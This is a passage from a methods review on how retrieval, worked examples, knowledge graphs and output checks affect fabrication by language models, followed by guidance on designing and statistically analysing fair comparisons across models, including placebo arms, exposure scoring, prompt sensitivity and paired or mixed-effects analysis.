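| Data science, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 32.2 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Data science, GPT-4o | 51.0 | 51.2 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| Truck signals, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 70.9 | 84.6 | 91.0 |
| Truck signals, GPT-4o | 71.2 | 87.8 | 91.1 | 96.5 |

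The table omits Llama 3.3 70B because its published totals are inconsistent. Graph facts reportedly raised its score by 0.1 points overall, but by at least 0.5 points on every library.

Solved cases beat graph facts in every row, but this doesn't clearly show that examples help more than knowledge, because a solved case contains facts too, such as which function to call and how. The truck baseline also seems to have included fixed examples that the researchers picked by hand. If so, the gain there came from finding a relevant case, not from having examples at all.

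The data science results may also overstate how much the cases help. The benchmark's 1,000 tasks are variations on 451 original questions, and the researchers drew their cases from 300 of the tasks and tested on the other 700. Unless they kept variants of the same question in the same set, the search could often return a near-copy of the task being tested.

Graph facts raised GPT-4o's score by only 0.2 points on the public libraries but by 16.6 on the truck signals. The public documentation was probably in GPT-4o's training data, which fits the finding that retrieval helps most with facts a model lacks. The scores do not show how much of the gain came from fewer invented function names, because a program that calls a real function but has faulty logic also fails.

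### Retrieval against checks on the output

Retrieval can increase the number of unsupported claims along with the number of correct ones. She, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MEVINCE*, had GPT-4o identify ATT&CK techniques in 55 whole reports on malware, using four methods:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.205 | 0.194 | 0.189 |
| Retrieval | 0.191 | 0.424 | 0.251 |
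| Structured extraction | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| MEVINCE | 0.384 | 0.302 | 0.310 |

In the MEVINCE system, GPT-4o extracts each behaviour and the passage that describes it, and notes whether the malware did it or the report only mentions it. A program then finds matching techniques, including ones that are easy to confuse, and GPT-4o accepts or rejects each one, or abstains. Finally, the program checks that the report contains the evidence each technique requires.

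Retrieval found the most techniques, but on average 81% of those it named in a report were not in the reference list, compared with 62% for MEVINCE. Some of these may be correct, because the list omits some behaviours. She and colleagues argue that models wrongly treat a retrieved definition of a technique as evidence that the malware used it. In a report on the njRAT worm that covers 21 techniques, the direct prompt identified five exactly and added three false ones, while retrieval identified three and added 12.

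The final check explains only a small part of MEVINCE's advantage. It removed 25 wrong techniques and three right ones, which raised precision from 0.366 to 0.384. Most of the improvement came from earlier steps, in which the system gathers evidence and lets the model reject candidates. The methods also used different prompts, so a retrieval prompt that required a supporting passage might reduce the difference.

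In medical coding, retrieval has had mixed success at preventing invented codes. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) tested 33 models on picking codes from a list of search results, and most invented almost none. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), models had to read doctors' notes, identify the diagnoses and supply the codes. They fabricated codes without retrieval, and some still invented diagnoses with it. This second task is harder, and one of the models had only 270 million parameters. The paper suggests separating diagnosis from code lookup, which would make the last step a simpler choice.

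### Graphs against text

In an early comparison, retrieved text worked better than structured knowledge. Barkley and van der Merwe (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates*, tested Llama 3 8B on 1,000 trivia questions. One method gave the model web search results. Another had the model draft an answer, then look up a relevant entity and property in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The table shows averages over three runs at the lowest temperature.

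| Method | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 617 | 383 | 0 |
| Web search | 676 | 324 | 0 |
| Wikidata | 546 | 327 | 127 |
| Five attempts, abstain if they conflict | 574 | 246 | 181 |

Web search and Wikidata left almost the same number of wrong answers, but web search produced 130 more correct ones. The Wikidata method often found no relevant entry and gave no answer. The method with the fewest wrong answers asked the model each question five times and abstained if the answers disagreed, using no outside material.

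In a separate test on trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave more wrong answers when it could choose its own tools. It gave 321 wrong answers without tools, 331 with web search, and 396 with web search, Wikipedia and a Python interpreter. Newer models use tools far more reliably, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash had more success with Wikidata in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system let Qwen2.5 32B choose among several matching entities, fetch their properties, write its own queries and, if necessary, read a Wikipedia article. They tested it on 80 multi-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born. The number of factual answers rose from 31 to 62 according to one automated scorer, from 26 to 48 according to another, and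 from 31 to 60 according to a judge model.

These gains do not show that a graph is better than text, because the study did not test ordinary text retrieval. The system with tools was also the only one that could read Wikipedia, the main source of the reference answers. In a further check of 79 answers, the retrieved material did not fully support 25. The other scorers accepted five of those 25, so the model may have supplied some correct facts from its weights.

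Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, giving two models the same documents either as text or as a knowledge graph made from that text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with nearly the same prompt for both.

| Test | GPT-3.5, text | GPT-3.5, graph | GPT-4o-mini, text | GPT-4o-mini, graph |
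|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts, no noise | 55.0 | 83.8 | 82.0 | 79.8 |
| Combining facts, 40% noise | 34.0 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| Documents with false facts | 9.0 | 1.0 | 71.0 | 11.1 |

"Noise" means documents that don't help to answer the question. The graph greatly helped GPT-3.5 combine facts but slightly hurt GPT-4o-mini. Part of GPT-3.5's gain may come from GPT-4o-mini, which built all the graphs and so had already processed some of the text. When documents contained false information, the graph hurt both models. It may have removed surrounding text that would have helped GPT-4o-mini detect the errors.

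Amamou and colleagues conclude that graphs make models more robust, but they base this partly on versions with new prompts. One of these versions raised GPT-4o-mini's graph score without noise to 87.9%, eight points above the score in the table. The documents were the same, so the improvement came from the prompt. When the documents lacked the answer, even the most cautious version declined to answer only 43% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and 33% with GPT-3.5.

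In a newer study, *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes*, Wright (2027) found that structured knowledge clearly outperformed vector search, though the study's design favours that result. The study compared two ways of giving Claude Opus 5 the notes for a university course, a vector search that returned five chunks and a wiki of linked pages that a language model had written from the notes. On 59 questions, a judge model gave the wiki answers an average of 9.95 out of 10 and the vector-search answers 9.05. It judged 98% of the wiki answers fully supported, compared with 81% for vector search. On the 14 questions that required several pages, the figures were 100% and 64%.

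But the wiki arm received the same pages for every question, and those pages covered everything the questions required. As Wright acknowledges, this arm had no search step that could fail. It was close to oracle retrieval, so the gap may come from complete context rather than from links between pages.

With vector search, the model gave 11 answers containing unsupported claims, and in nine of those cases the search had found relevant material. Wright infers that isolated chunks lead a model to fill in what is missing. However, for a question about one topic, a search counted as successful if it returned any chunk from the right page, even if the answer was in another chunk. Some of the nine contexts may therefore have been insufficient, and some of the unsupported details may have been true. Wright also cites an earlier preregistered comparison by Cochran, in which vector search was better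 for looking up single facts and a wiki was better for combining research papers.

### Combined approaches

Combining approaches usually works better than using one alone, but often only slightly. In the DomAgent tests, graph facts and a solved case together beat the case alone by 0.3 to 2.6 points on data science and by 5.4 to 6.5 on truck signals. The combined gain was roughly the sum of the separate gains on data science, but less than the sum on truck signals. There, Qwen gained 31 points from the graph, 45 from a case and 51 from both, partly because it could have gained at most 60.

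Wang and colleagues improved results further by training a model to compare the retrieved facts with the case and discard irrelevant ones, which raised Qwen's score on truck signals from 91.0% to 96.6%. They also used the graph to choose cases that covered as many functions as possible. Choosing 30% of the available cases this way worked about as well as choosing 80% at random, which matters when engineers have to write the cases by hand.

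Retrieval also improved answers with all three styles of prompt tested in *Combining Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation with LLMs for Reading Content Recommendations* (2026), which used 30 questions. The gain was largest with few-shot prompts. Groundedness, a score for factual support, rose by 31 points for every model, although such scores can count true claims as unsupported.

Examples can also help a model follow an ontology. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) describes models that extracted facts with an ontology in the prompt. All of them added plausible details that were not in the text, particularly when they had no examples or the passage held too little data. Their output matched the ontology much better when they had examples.

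### Why the results cannot be pooled

The table lists the main comparisons and the chief difficulty in interpreting each.

| Study | Test and models | Approaches | Measure | Chief difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Statements in stories, 2 models | Retrieval, examples | Correct yes/no replies | Wrong format counts as an error |
| Ryan and colleagues | 2,076 sentences, 7 models | Examples, retrieval with examples | F1 | Only one model had retrieval |
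| Wang and colleagues | Two sets of coding tasks, 4 models | Graph facts, solved cases, both | Programs that pass tests | Cases also supply facts |
| She and colleagues | 55 reports, GPT-4o | Retrieval, extraction, checked output | Precision, recall, F1 | Prompts differ |
| Amamou and colleagues | Noisy or false documents, 2 models | Text, graph | Accuracy, refusals | One model built the graphs for both |
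| Wright | 59 questions, Claude Opus 5 | Vector search, wiki | Judge's score, support | Wiki arm had all the relevant pages |
| Alsayyed and colleagues | 80 questions, Qwen2.5 32B | No retrieval, Wikidata | Factual answers | No text-retrieval arm |
| Barkley and van der Merwe | 1,000 questions, Llama 3 8B | Web search, Wikidata | Correct and wrong answers | One small, old model |

An average across these studies would mean little because none of them counts fabrications separately from other errors, and their measures can't be reliably converted into one another. Roig showed that accuracy in particular is a poor guide to fabrication.

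Studies also use different names for similar methods. The "few-shot" arm in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) retrieves three hospital discharge summaries with their correct codes, much like the method that *DomAgent* calls case-based reasoning.

Many studies use weak baselines, and the gains they report may shrink if the baseline model is allowed to abstain. In the trivia test, giving the model five attempts and a rule for abstaining reduced wrong answers more than web search did. In the PEN-STACK tests, an instruction prevented almost as many fabrications as tools did. Unequal information, as in Wright's study, causes a similar problem, and a fair comparison has to remove it.

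Most of the studies also test too few models to show whether an approach's effect varies between them. A ranking of language models with one search system may not hold with another. In *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 lowered groundedness by 9 to 10 points with two of the vector-search models but made no detectable difference with a third.

Despite these problems, models usually gave more correct answers about code, threat reports and trivia when they received relevant outside material than when they received only the question. Checks and verified lists also reduced unsupported output, but did not eliminate it, in both MEVINCE and TRACE's food-pantry directory.

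Other rankings reverse from one task or model to another. Examples beat retrieval in *OnionEval*, where the 8B model already had the facts, but retrieval added more than examples did in the threat reports, where models needed definitions. Given the same documents, GPT-3.5 did better with graphs and GPT-4o-mini did better with text. A ranking found on one model may therefore not hold on another.

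## Designing a fair comparison across models

Testing which kind of help reduces fabrication requires giving every arm the same information, while choosing a finished system to deploy requires giving every system the same budget. A test designed for one purpose can give the wrong answer for the other.

### Equal information or equal budgets

To compare text with structured records fairly, the tester has to put the same facts in both. If one arm gives the model a catalogue paragraph about a screw and another gives it a database record, but only the record mentions that DIN 912 is withdrawn, the record may do better because of that extra fact rather than its form. Few-shot examples can't supply the same facts, but the tester can still draw them from the same source and give every arm the same instructions.

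A buyer comparing systems doesn't need to give the models the same facts, because a better search engine is a good reason to choose a system. The systems should instead have the same limits on cost, response time and development work. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) reports a large difference in cost between two methods. Putting whole documents in the context used about 248,000 input tokens and cost $0.118 per question on average. Retrieving parts of them used about 8,500 tokens and cost less than half a cent, not counting the search itself.

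Unequal token budgets can make a complicated method look better than it is. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), plain retrieval improved when it could use as many tokens as a graph-based method. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025), ReadAgent, a multi-stage system, used 86,000 tokens on average on one benchmark but did worse than a simple single-pass search that used about 20,000.

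### Eight arms for every model

To see whether an approach affects two models differently, the tester has to run both models with and without it. A crossed design runs every model in every arm on the same test items. All eight arms in the table except the first include the same instruction to abstain when unsure.

| Arm | What the model receives | What the test can't show without this arm |
|---|---|---|
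| Nothing added | The question and a format line | How often the model fabricates by default |
| Instruction only | The instruction to abstain when unsure | Whether other arms' gains come from the instruction |
| Placebo context | Text of matching length and form without the useful content | Whether any added text would have the same effect |
| Examples | Solved cases, some of them abstentions | Whether a pattern helps when the fact is missing |
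| Real retrieval | Search results | What happens when the search fails |
| Oracle retrieval | A passage that contains the answer | Whether errors come from the search or the model |
| Structured facts | The facts in the oracle passage, as a record | Whether the form of the facts matters |
| Enforced limits | The same record, with a restricted answer field | What the restriction adds to the facts |

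The last three arms are oracle retrieval, structured facts, and structured facts with enforced limits. The second changes only the form of the information, and the third adds only the limits. For unanswerable items, the oracle arm keeps the ordinary search results, while both structured arms provide a record that lacks the requested detail.

With six models, 300 items and three wordings of the prompt, the test needs

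6 models × 8 arms × 300 items × 3 wordings = 43,200 calls

That is 7,200 calls per model. At the retrieval costs above, the total would be about $200, but those figures come from small models, and large ones cost much more. Prompt tuning, repeated runs and judge models add more calls. Whether 300 items are enough depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect.

Using the same items in every arm matters because some provoke far more fabrication than others. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on requests for code, many of which mentioned things that do not exist. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation. When a prompt mentioned an invented package for the npm code library, models went along with it 94% of the time. An arm with more items of this kind would look worse for that reason alone.

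A tester who can't run all eight arms should choose which to drop based on the research question. In a study of which information helps, the tester can drop the arm with enforced limits first, because the restricted field can't contain an invented identifier. The tester then won't learn how often the limit produces a valid but wrong code. Dropping real retrieval next leaves six arms and 32,400 calls, but no evidence about failed searches.

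A tester who is choosing between finished systems and needs to cut arms can drop the placebo and oracle arms first. Without them, the tester can still pick the best system but won't know why it won or whether a better search engine would change the result. The arm with nothing added is the next one to drop, whatever the purpose of the comparison.

The comparison should keep the instruction-only arm, because the instruction alone can produce much of the improvement. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three OpenAI models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of items by default. An instruction alone reduced the rate to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, although both then declined 10% of the answerable questions.

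### Exposure: how much of the answer is in the context

One condition in a comparison can score well because its context contains the words the scorer checks for. In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) measured how much of a result this can explain. O'Hare had built a system that gives language models extracts from an ontology of 8,146 concepts, and a program generated 510 questions from the same ontology. For example, the expected answer to a question about the immediate parent concept of "Affective Computing" was "Human Computer Interaction".

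Ten models answered each question with and without an extract of up to 1,500 tokens. The score was recall, the share of expected names that appeared in the answer. Average recall rose from 0.265 without the extracts to about 0.92 with them. O'Hare then scored the extracts themselves as if they were answers, and their recall was 0.964, higher than any model's.

An expected name is exposed if it appears in the text the model receives. For question *i*, let G_i be the set of expected names and S_i the supplied text. Let m(t, X) be 1 if the name t appears in the text X and 0 if it doesn't. A copy of the supplied text would score

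c_i = Σ m(t, S_i) / |G_i|, summed over every name t in G_i

The model's recall, r_i, is calculated with the same formula, using the model's answer in place of S_i. The model's gain over copying is r_i − c_i. If an extract contains all four expected names and the model's answer gives three, the gain is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. Averaged over all questions, the gain was negative for every model, from −0.022 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to −0.067 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

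O'Hare also counted omissions and additions separately, because they can cancel out in an average. The table covers 1,136 expected names for each of the ten models.

| | In the answer | Not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the supplied text | 9,865 | 735 |
| Not in the supplied text | 3 | 757 |

The models repeated 93% of the exposed names and almost never supplied a missing one. Without the extracts, they had produced 92 of the 760 names in the bottom row. The extracts may have displaced what the models knew, or the models may have followed an instruction to treat the extracts as authoritative. O'Hare's experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

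The large rise in recall therefore shows that the search found the right text and the models passed most of it on, but not whether the models reasoned. If an extract contains the facts that Project A uses Module B and that Module B requires Component C, a model has to combine them to work out which component Project A needs, yet it would get full marks for recall by copying the extract. Copying would not make the answer better either, because a reader would have to search through the extract.

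Recall also does not measure fabrication. An answer with every expected name and ten invented ones would score 1.0, and O'Hare states that the study did not measure such additions.

A separate experiment tested whether the content of the extracts mattered. Qwen3.8-27B answered 57 questions, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 5. O'Hare altered the extracts in four ways, and the table shows the average gain over answers without any extract.

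| Extract | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Intact | +0.81 |
| Sentences in random order | +0.75 |
| Names of the main concepts masked | +0.75 |
| Extract for a different question | +0.63 |
| Random sections of the ontology, same length | +0.60 |

The masked version replaced the names of the concepts matched by the search with labels such as "Entity-1". On the questions answered in both versions, masked and intact extracts scored the same on average (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.23 to +0.23). The content may still have mattered, because masking left the names of the answers in place and the question still named its subject, so the model could perhaps work out what "Entity-1" was.

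The conditions in the last two rows are closer to a true placebo, and they produced about three-quarters of the gain. The intact extract scored only 0.15 points higher than the extract for a different question (interval −0.13 to +0.45), so the right content may have added anything from nothing to almost half a point.

These placebos, too, contained relevant terms. On average, the extracts for other questions named 29% of the main concepts for the right question, and the random sections named 17%. A tester should search every placebo text for the correct answer and replace any text that contains it.

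O'Hare lists other limits. The study used a single ontology, written almost entirely by language models, and no person scored the answers. It had no arm with ordinary text retrieval, so it can't show whether a graph is better than text. The extracts also did well partly because the questions used the ontology's vocabulary. When GPT-4.1 reworded the questions to avoid those terms, average exposure fell from 0.964 to 0.328. Copying test questions from a collection's headings will inflate keyword search scores in the same way, so test questions should use the words real users would.

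Exposure is still a useful check on whether arms contain equal information, and the tester can calculate it before running any model. If 95% of the records contain the right standard but only 80% of the search results do, the records may score better because of their coverage rather than their form. The tester can also count fabrications separately for exposed and unexposed answers. Exposure is a weaker test than sufficient context because the right standard number may appear next to the wrong screw.

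### How much the wording changes the result

A model's tendency to abstain can depend heavily on how the prompt is phrased. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) gave seven models only the transcripts of recordings in which people read neutral sentences aloud with one hand in cold or warm water. The models had to rate the speaker's pain or abstain. The sentences were assigned at random and had nothing to do with pain, so abstaining was the right response.

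With ordinary prompts, six of the models abstained at least 99% of the time. Other prompts added pressure, such as a claim that a physician needed a number immediately and that abstaining was not an option. With this kind of authority prompt, one model's abstention rate ranged from 18% to 100% across equivalent phrasings, each tested on 51 sentences.

When models gave a number after being ordered to answer, most expressed low confidence in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave confident ratings 53% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 76%, compared with at most 15% for the others. An order to answer is an extreme case, and a model that gives a number is partly following the instruction. But Gemini had appeared as cautious as the best models under ordinary prompts, so a test with one mild wording would have missed the difference.

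A model's average accuracy can also stay stable while its individual answers change. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 older models on multiple-choice questions. On a medical set, Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% however the options were ordered, but reordering them changed its answers to about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had nearly the same accuracy but changed only 31% of its answers. Claims about individual questions therefore require testing each question in several wordings, even when the overall rate hardly changes.

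Retrieval improved overall accuracy in that study but added another source of variation, because rephrasing a question sometimes led the search to different documents and changed the answer. To keep this effect out of a comparison of models, a tester can run the search once per item and give every model the same results. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) did this with 20 models. It also marked the items for which the search had failed, so that the analysis could separate search quality from the models' use of the text. A test of finished systems should count those failures in the score.

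Prompt wording does not always affect how often models hallucinate. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested three versions of a prompt asking who wrote each of 1,004 academic papers, and the models' average hallucination rates barely changed.

Some apparent sensitivity to prompt wording also comes from rigid scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and measured how similarly the versions ranked the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order never changed. For four open models on a set of science questions, the correlation was 0.30 when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options and 0.92 when a judge model compared written answers with the key.

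But the scoring did not explain everything. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also found that, for 27% of the questions they checked, at least one of the 12 versions changed whether the answer was correct.

The wording of a judge model's prompt can also affect the ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions instead of the questions. In a test of factual correctness, models changed rank in 43% of the comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. In a dialogue test, the ranking never changed. Researchers should therefore fix the judge's prompt before the test and use the same prompt for every arm. Repeating the judging with a second wording can show whether the ranking depends on the prompt.

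### Equal tuning for each model and arm

A prompt shared by every model can still favour one of them. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) compared five anonymous models from 2024 on eight tasks, first with a shared prompt and then with instructions tuned automatically for each model. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.23 on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). This means that roughly four of the ten pairs of models changed order.

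Tuning barely changed the models' ranking for routing user requests but tended to reverse it for answering questions as a product consultant. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so chance may explain some of the changes, particularly where the models' scores were close.

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models with five prompting methods and found that the models' rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks. On a benchmark that requires medical calculations, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% with the standard prompt. With the best prompt for each model, they scored 34.7% and 35.3%.

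The standard prompt included no instruction to reason. o3 Mini reasons without one, so it gained almost nothing from a better prompt, while Claude gained 14 points from an instruction to work step by step. Across all models and benchmarks, that instruction raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%, and more elaborate tuning raised it only to 66.3%. Many of the smaller changes in rank were within the margin of error.

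Tuning can change the ranking of more recent models too. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored lower than GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor on chess puzzles before tuning and higher than both afterward. The experiment included 141 tuning runs and cost about $800, so tuning all 48 combinations of model and arm in the crossed design need not be expensive.

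These three studies measured task performance, not fabrication, but they show why a tester should put as much effort into the baseline prompt as into the retrieval prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, the models behind vector search, and found that giving one of them its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults was enough to change the leaderboard. A retrieval arm contains an embedding model, so tuning that model's prompt also counts as tuning the arm.

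Whether to tune prompts depends on the question. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, recommends fixed prompts for testing the effect of a particular prompt, but allows testers to adapt them to find out what a model can do. The scoring should be the same in either case. For a comparison of grounding methods, it makes sense to report results with both a shared prompt and a tuned one, because readers need to know if an approach helps a model only with the tuned prompt.

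Equal tuning means the same number of candidate prompts, the same development questions and the same measure of success for each combination. The measure should penalise fabrications, so that tuning doesn't encourage guessing. Some tuning programs also add worked examples to the prompt, which would turn every arm into a few-shot arm. These programs should change only the instructions in every arm except the few-shot arm.

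### Models and their settings

The tester should record the exact version of each model, because a product name can refer to different versions over time. Aali and colleagues list identifiers that include release dates. O'Hare's local model was labelled "qwen3.8-27B" but was a compressed derivative of that model. If a provider offers no fixed version, the tester can run the arms in mixed order instead of one after another, which spreads the effect of an unannounced update across all of them.

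Each model should use the same reasoning setting in every arm. Settings are harder to match between companies, since one company's "low" may allow more reasoning than another's "medium". A tester can set a common limit on output tokens and report how many each model used.

The token limit has to leave room for both the reasoning and the answer. In an early version of O'Hare's experiment with altered extracts, the limit was 1,536 tokens, and between 36% and 50% of the replies in each arm were empty because the model had used all its tokens on reasoning. With 4,096 tokens and a second attempt at 8,192, the share of empty replies fell to between 2% and 5%. A higher limit doesn't always solve the problem. In *Refusing the Impossible*, two MiniMax models sometimes used all 16,384 tokens without answering. Discarding empty replies would leave each arm with a different set of questions.

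Built-in web search and memory of earlier conversations should be off in every arm. With search on, the arm with nothing added becomes a retrieval arm, and the model may find the test questions online. Testers can check whether the settings worked by reading logs of the tools each model used. If a buyer plans to use a product's own search, testers can add it as a separate arm.

### Choosing the test items

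A model that has memorised the answers can make a useless retrieval system look good. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests for this with questions whose answers are known to be absent from the collection, so any answer the system gives can't have come from the documents. The method counts such an answer as a violation even if it is true, because accuracy scores would otherwise hide the system's reliance on memory. The violation count can therefore include true answers as well as fabrications.

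A model cannot have memorised facts from a fictional world, like those in Roig's simulated documents. Recent internal records can work almost as well if they have never been public. But neither kind of item shows what happens when a document conflicts with something the model knows. A good test therefore also includes some real, public items and reports results for public and non-public items separately. NAAIMES also recommends keeping questions or answers private so that later models can't train on them.

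Every arm should mix unanswerable items with answerable ones, as Roig's tests did. The tester has to check that the answer is missing. De and Pavuluri did this by training a simple program to predict pain from the transcripts. It did no better than chance, while the same kind of program did somewhat better when it used the sound of the voice. For parts and standards, searching the whole collection for the number and its older equivalents is enough.

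Worked examples, tuning questions and test questions should come from three separate groups. Aali and colleagues kept them separate and never gave the tuning programs the test questions. A random split isn't always enough. If a register lists the same screw in ten lengths, all ten entries should stay in the same group so that the model can't copy the standard from an example.

### Scoring the replies

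Both human judges and judge models should score replies without being shown which arm produced them. The tester can shuffle the replies and remove source labels and phrases such as "According to the context", but a long, detailed answer may still suggest retrieval. A second judge model from another company is a useful check. O'Hare used one when comparing answers from the complete system with those from the model alone. The first judge scored the system's answers 0.27 points higher on the five-point scale, and the second scored them 0.34 points higher.

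Scorers should also use the same evidence to check every arm. If they check each reply only against the text the model received, even correct facts from a model with no documents will count as unsupported. The PEN-STACK tests had this problem. A fairer rule is to check every reply against both the document collection and an independent reference, such as the official catalogue of standards.

This rule still gives the arm with enforced limits an advantage. The tester should therefore also count valid but wrong codes in every arm and check any explanation outside the restricted field, where the model can still invent an edition year or a size range.

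## Analysing the results: does the effect really differ between models?

Suppose a tester runs two models on the same 300 items, first with only an instruction to abstain when unsure, then with the same instruction plus retrieval. The table uses made-up numbers to show how many items led to a fabrication.

| Fabricated | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In both arms | 30 | 22 |
| Only without retrieval | 45 | 38 |
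| Only with retrieval | 20 | 25 |
| In neither arm | 205 | 215 |

Retrieval lowers model A's fabrications from 75 to 50 and model B's from 60 to 47. The p-value, the chance of a change at least this large if retrieval had no effect, is about 0.003 for A and 0.13 for B. These figures don't support the conclusion that retrieval works for A but not for B, even though only A's p-value is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

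### Testing the difference itself

Model A's fabrication rate fell by 8.3 percentage points and model B's by 4.3, so the effects differ by 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −3 to 11 points, so retrieval may have helped both models equally, or helped B slightly more.

*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) describes the mistake in its title. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows how large the gap in p-values can be. If two identical experiments give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, most readers would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second. Yet the two results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate), and differences of that size are common by chance.

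*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes an influential experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect in a game that involved trust (p = 0.04) but not in one that involved only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, but they never tested whether the two effects differed.

A non-significant result also doesn't show that an approach has no effect, as *Interaction effect* points out. Model B's interval runs from −0.8 to 9.5 points, so retrieval might help B by more than the 8.3 points measured for A.

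### Paired analysis by item

The p-values above come from McNemar's test, which compares two arms on the same items. It ignores items with the same outcome in both arms. For model A, that leaves 65 items, of which 45 improved with retrieval and 20 got worse. If retrieval made no difference, each of these items would be equally likely to improve or get worse. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 20 would then happen about 0.3% of the time.

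McNemar's test applies to one model at a time. To compare the effect between models, the tester can give each item a score for each model: 1 if retrieval removed a fabrication, −1 if it added one and 0 if nothing changed. Subtracting model B's score from model A's gives one number per item, D. The average of D is the difference between the effects, and its standard error is

SE = (standard deviation of D) / √(number of items)

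The interval of −3 to 11 points assumes that the two models' scores are unrelated. With the real item-by-item data, the formula accounts for any relationship between them.

Pairing makes the results more precise because it removes the variation between easy and hard items. In the example, the standard error of model A's effect is 2.6 points, but it would be 3.3 if the tester treated the two arms as separate sets of items. The tester would then need over 50% more items to get the same precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends reporting each model's score, the differences between models on the same questions, and the standard errors of those differences.

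Repeated tests of one item are not independent, so testing 300 items in three wordings is not equivalent to testing 900 separate items. The simplest solution is to average the results for each item across its wordings first. Another is to use a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of random samples drawn from the data. The samples should consist of whole items, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Groups of related items, such as ten lengths of the same screw, need the same treatment. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), the correct standard error for grouped questions was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored the groups.

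Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary intervals ignore the effects of prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judge model, which can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Messing found that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. Adding more items doesn't solve this problem, because it narrows the interval around a result that may hold for only one prompt and one judge.

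### A regression for many models and arms

With six models and eight arms, a single logistic regression is more convenient than dozens of separate tests. It works with the odds of fabrication, which are the probability of fabricating divided by the probability of not fabricating. It starts from baseline odds and multiplies them by one factor for the model, one for the arm and one for the item's difficulty. A further factor, the interaction, lets an arm's effect differ between models. If every interaction factor is 1, each arm changes the odds by the same proportion in every model.

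In symbols, for model *m*, arm *a* and item *i*,

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + α_m + β_a + γ_ma + u_i

Here p is the probability of fabrication, μ sets the baseline, and α, β, γ and u are the logarithms of the factors for model, arm, interaction and item. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The regression treats the item terms u_i as random draws from a normal distribution, so it estimates only how much they vary. In R's lme4 package, the formula is `fabricated ~ model * arm + (1 | item)`.

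Without the item terms, retrieval in the example multiplies model A's odds by 0.60 and model B's by 0.74, so the interaction factor is 0.60 / 0.74, or about 0.81. Including the item terms usually moves the arms' factors further from 1, because each factor then describes the change for a single item instead of a mix of easy and hard ones. If retrieval helps some items far more than others, the regression should also let the arm's effect vary by item. Otherwise its intervals may be too narrow.

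The tester checks for an interaction by fitting the regression with and without the γ terms and seeing whether those terms improve the fit by more than chance would. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to compare how people and language models interpret "if" sentences. Adding the interaction greatly improved the fit, which showed that the type of prompt affected accuracy differently in people and in models.

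Leaving out the item terms loses the benefit of pairing. Mandujano Reyes used a related regression for scores to compare six small models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. The standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points with a term for the subject only, and 1.30 after adding a term for each question.

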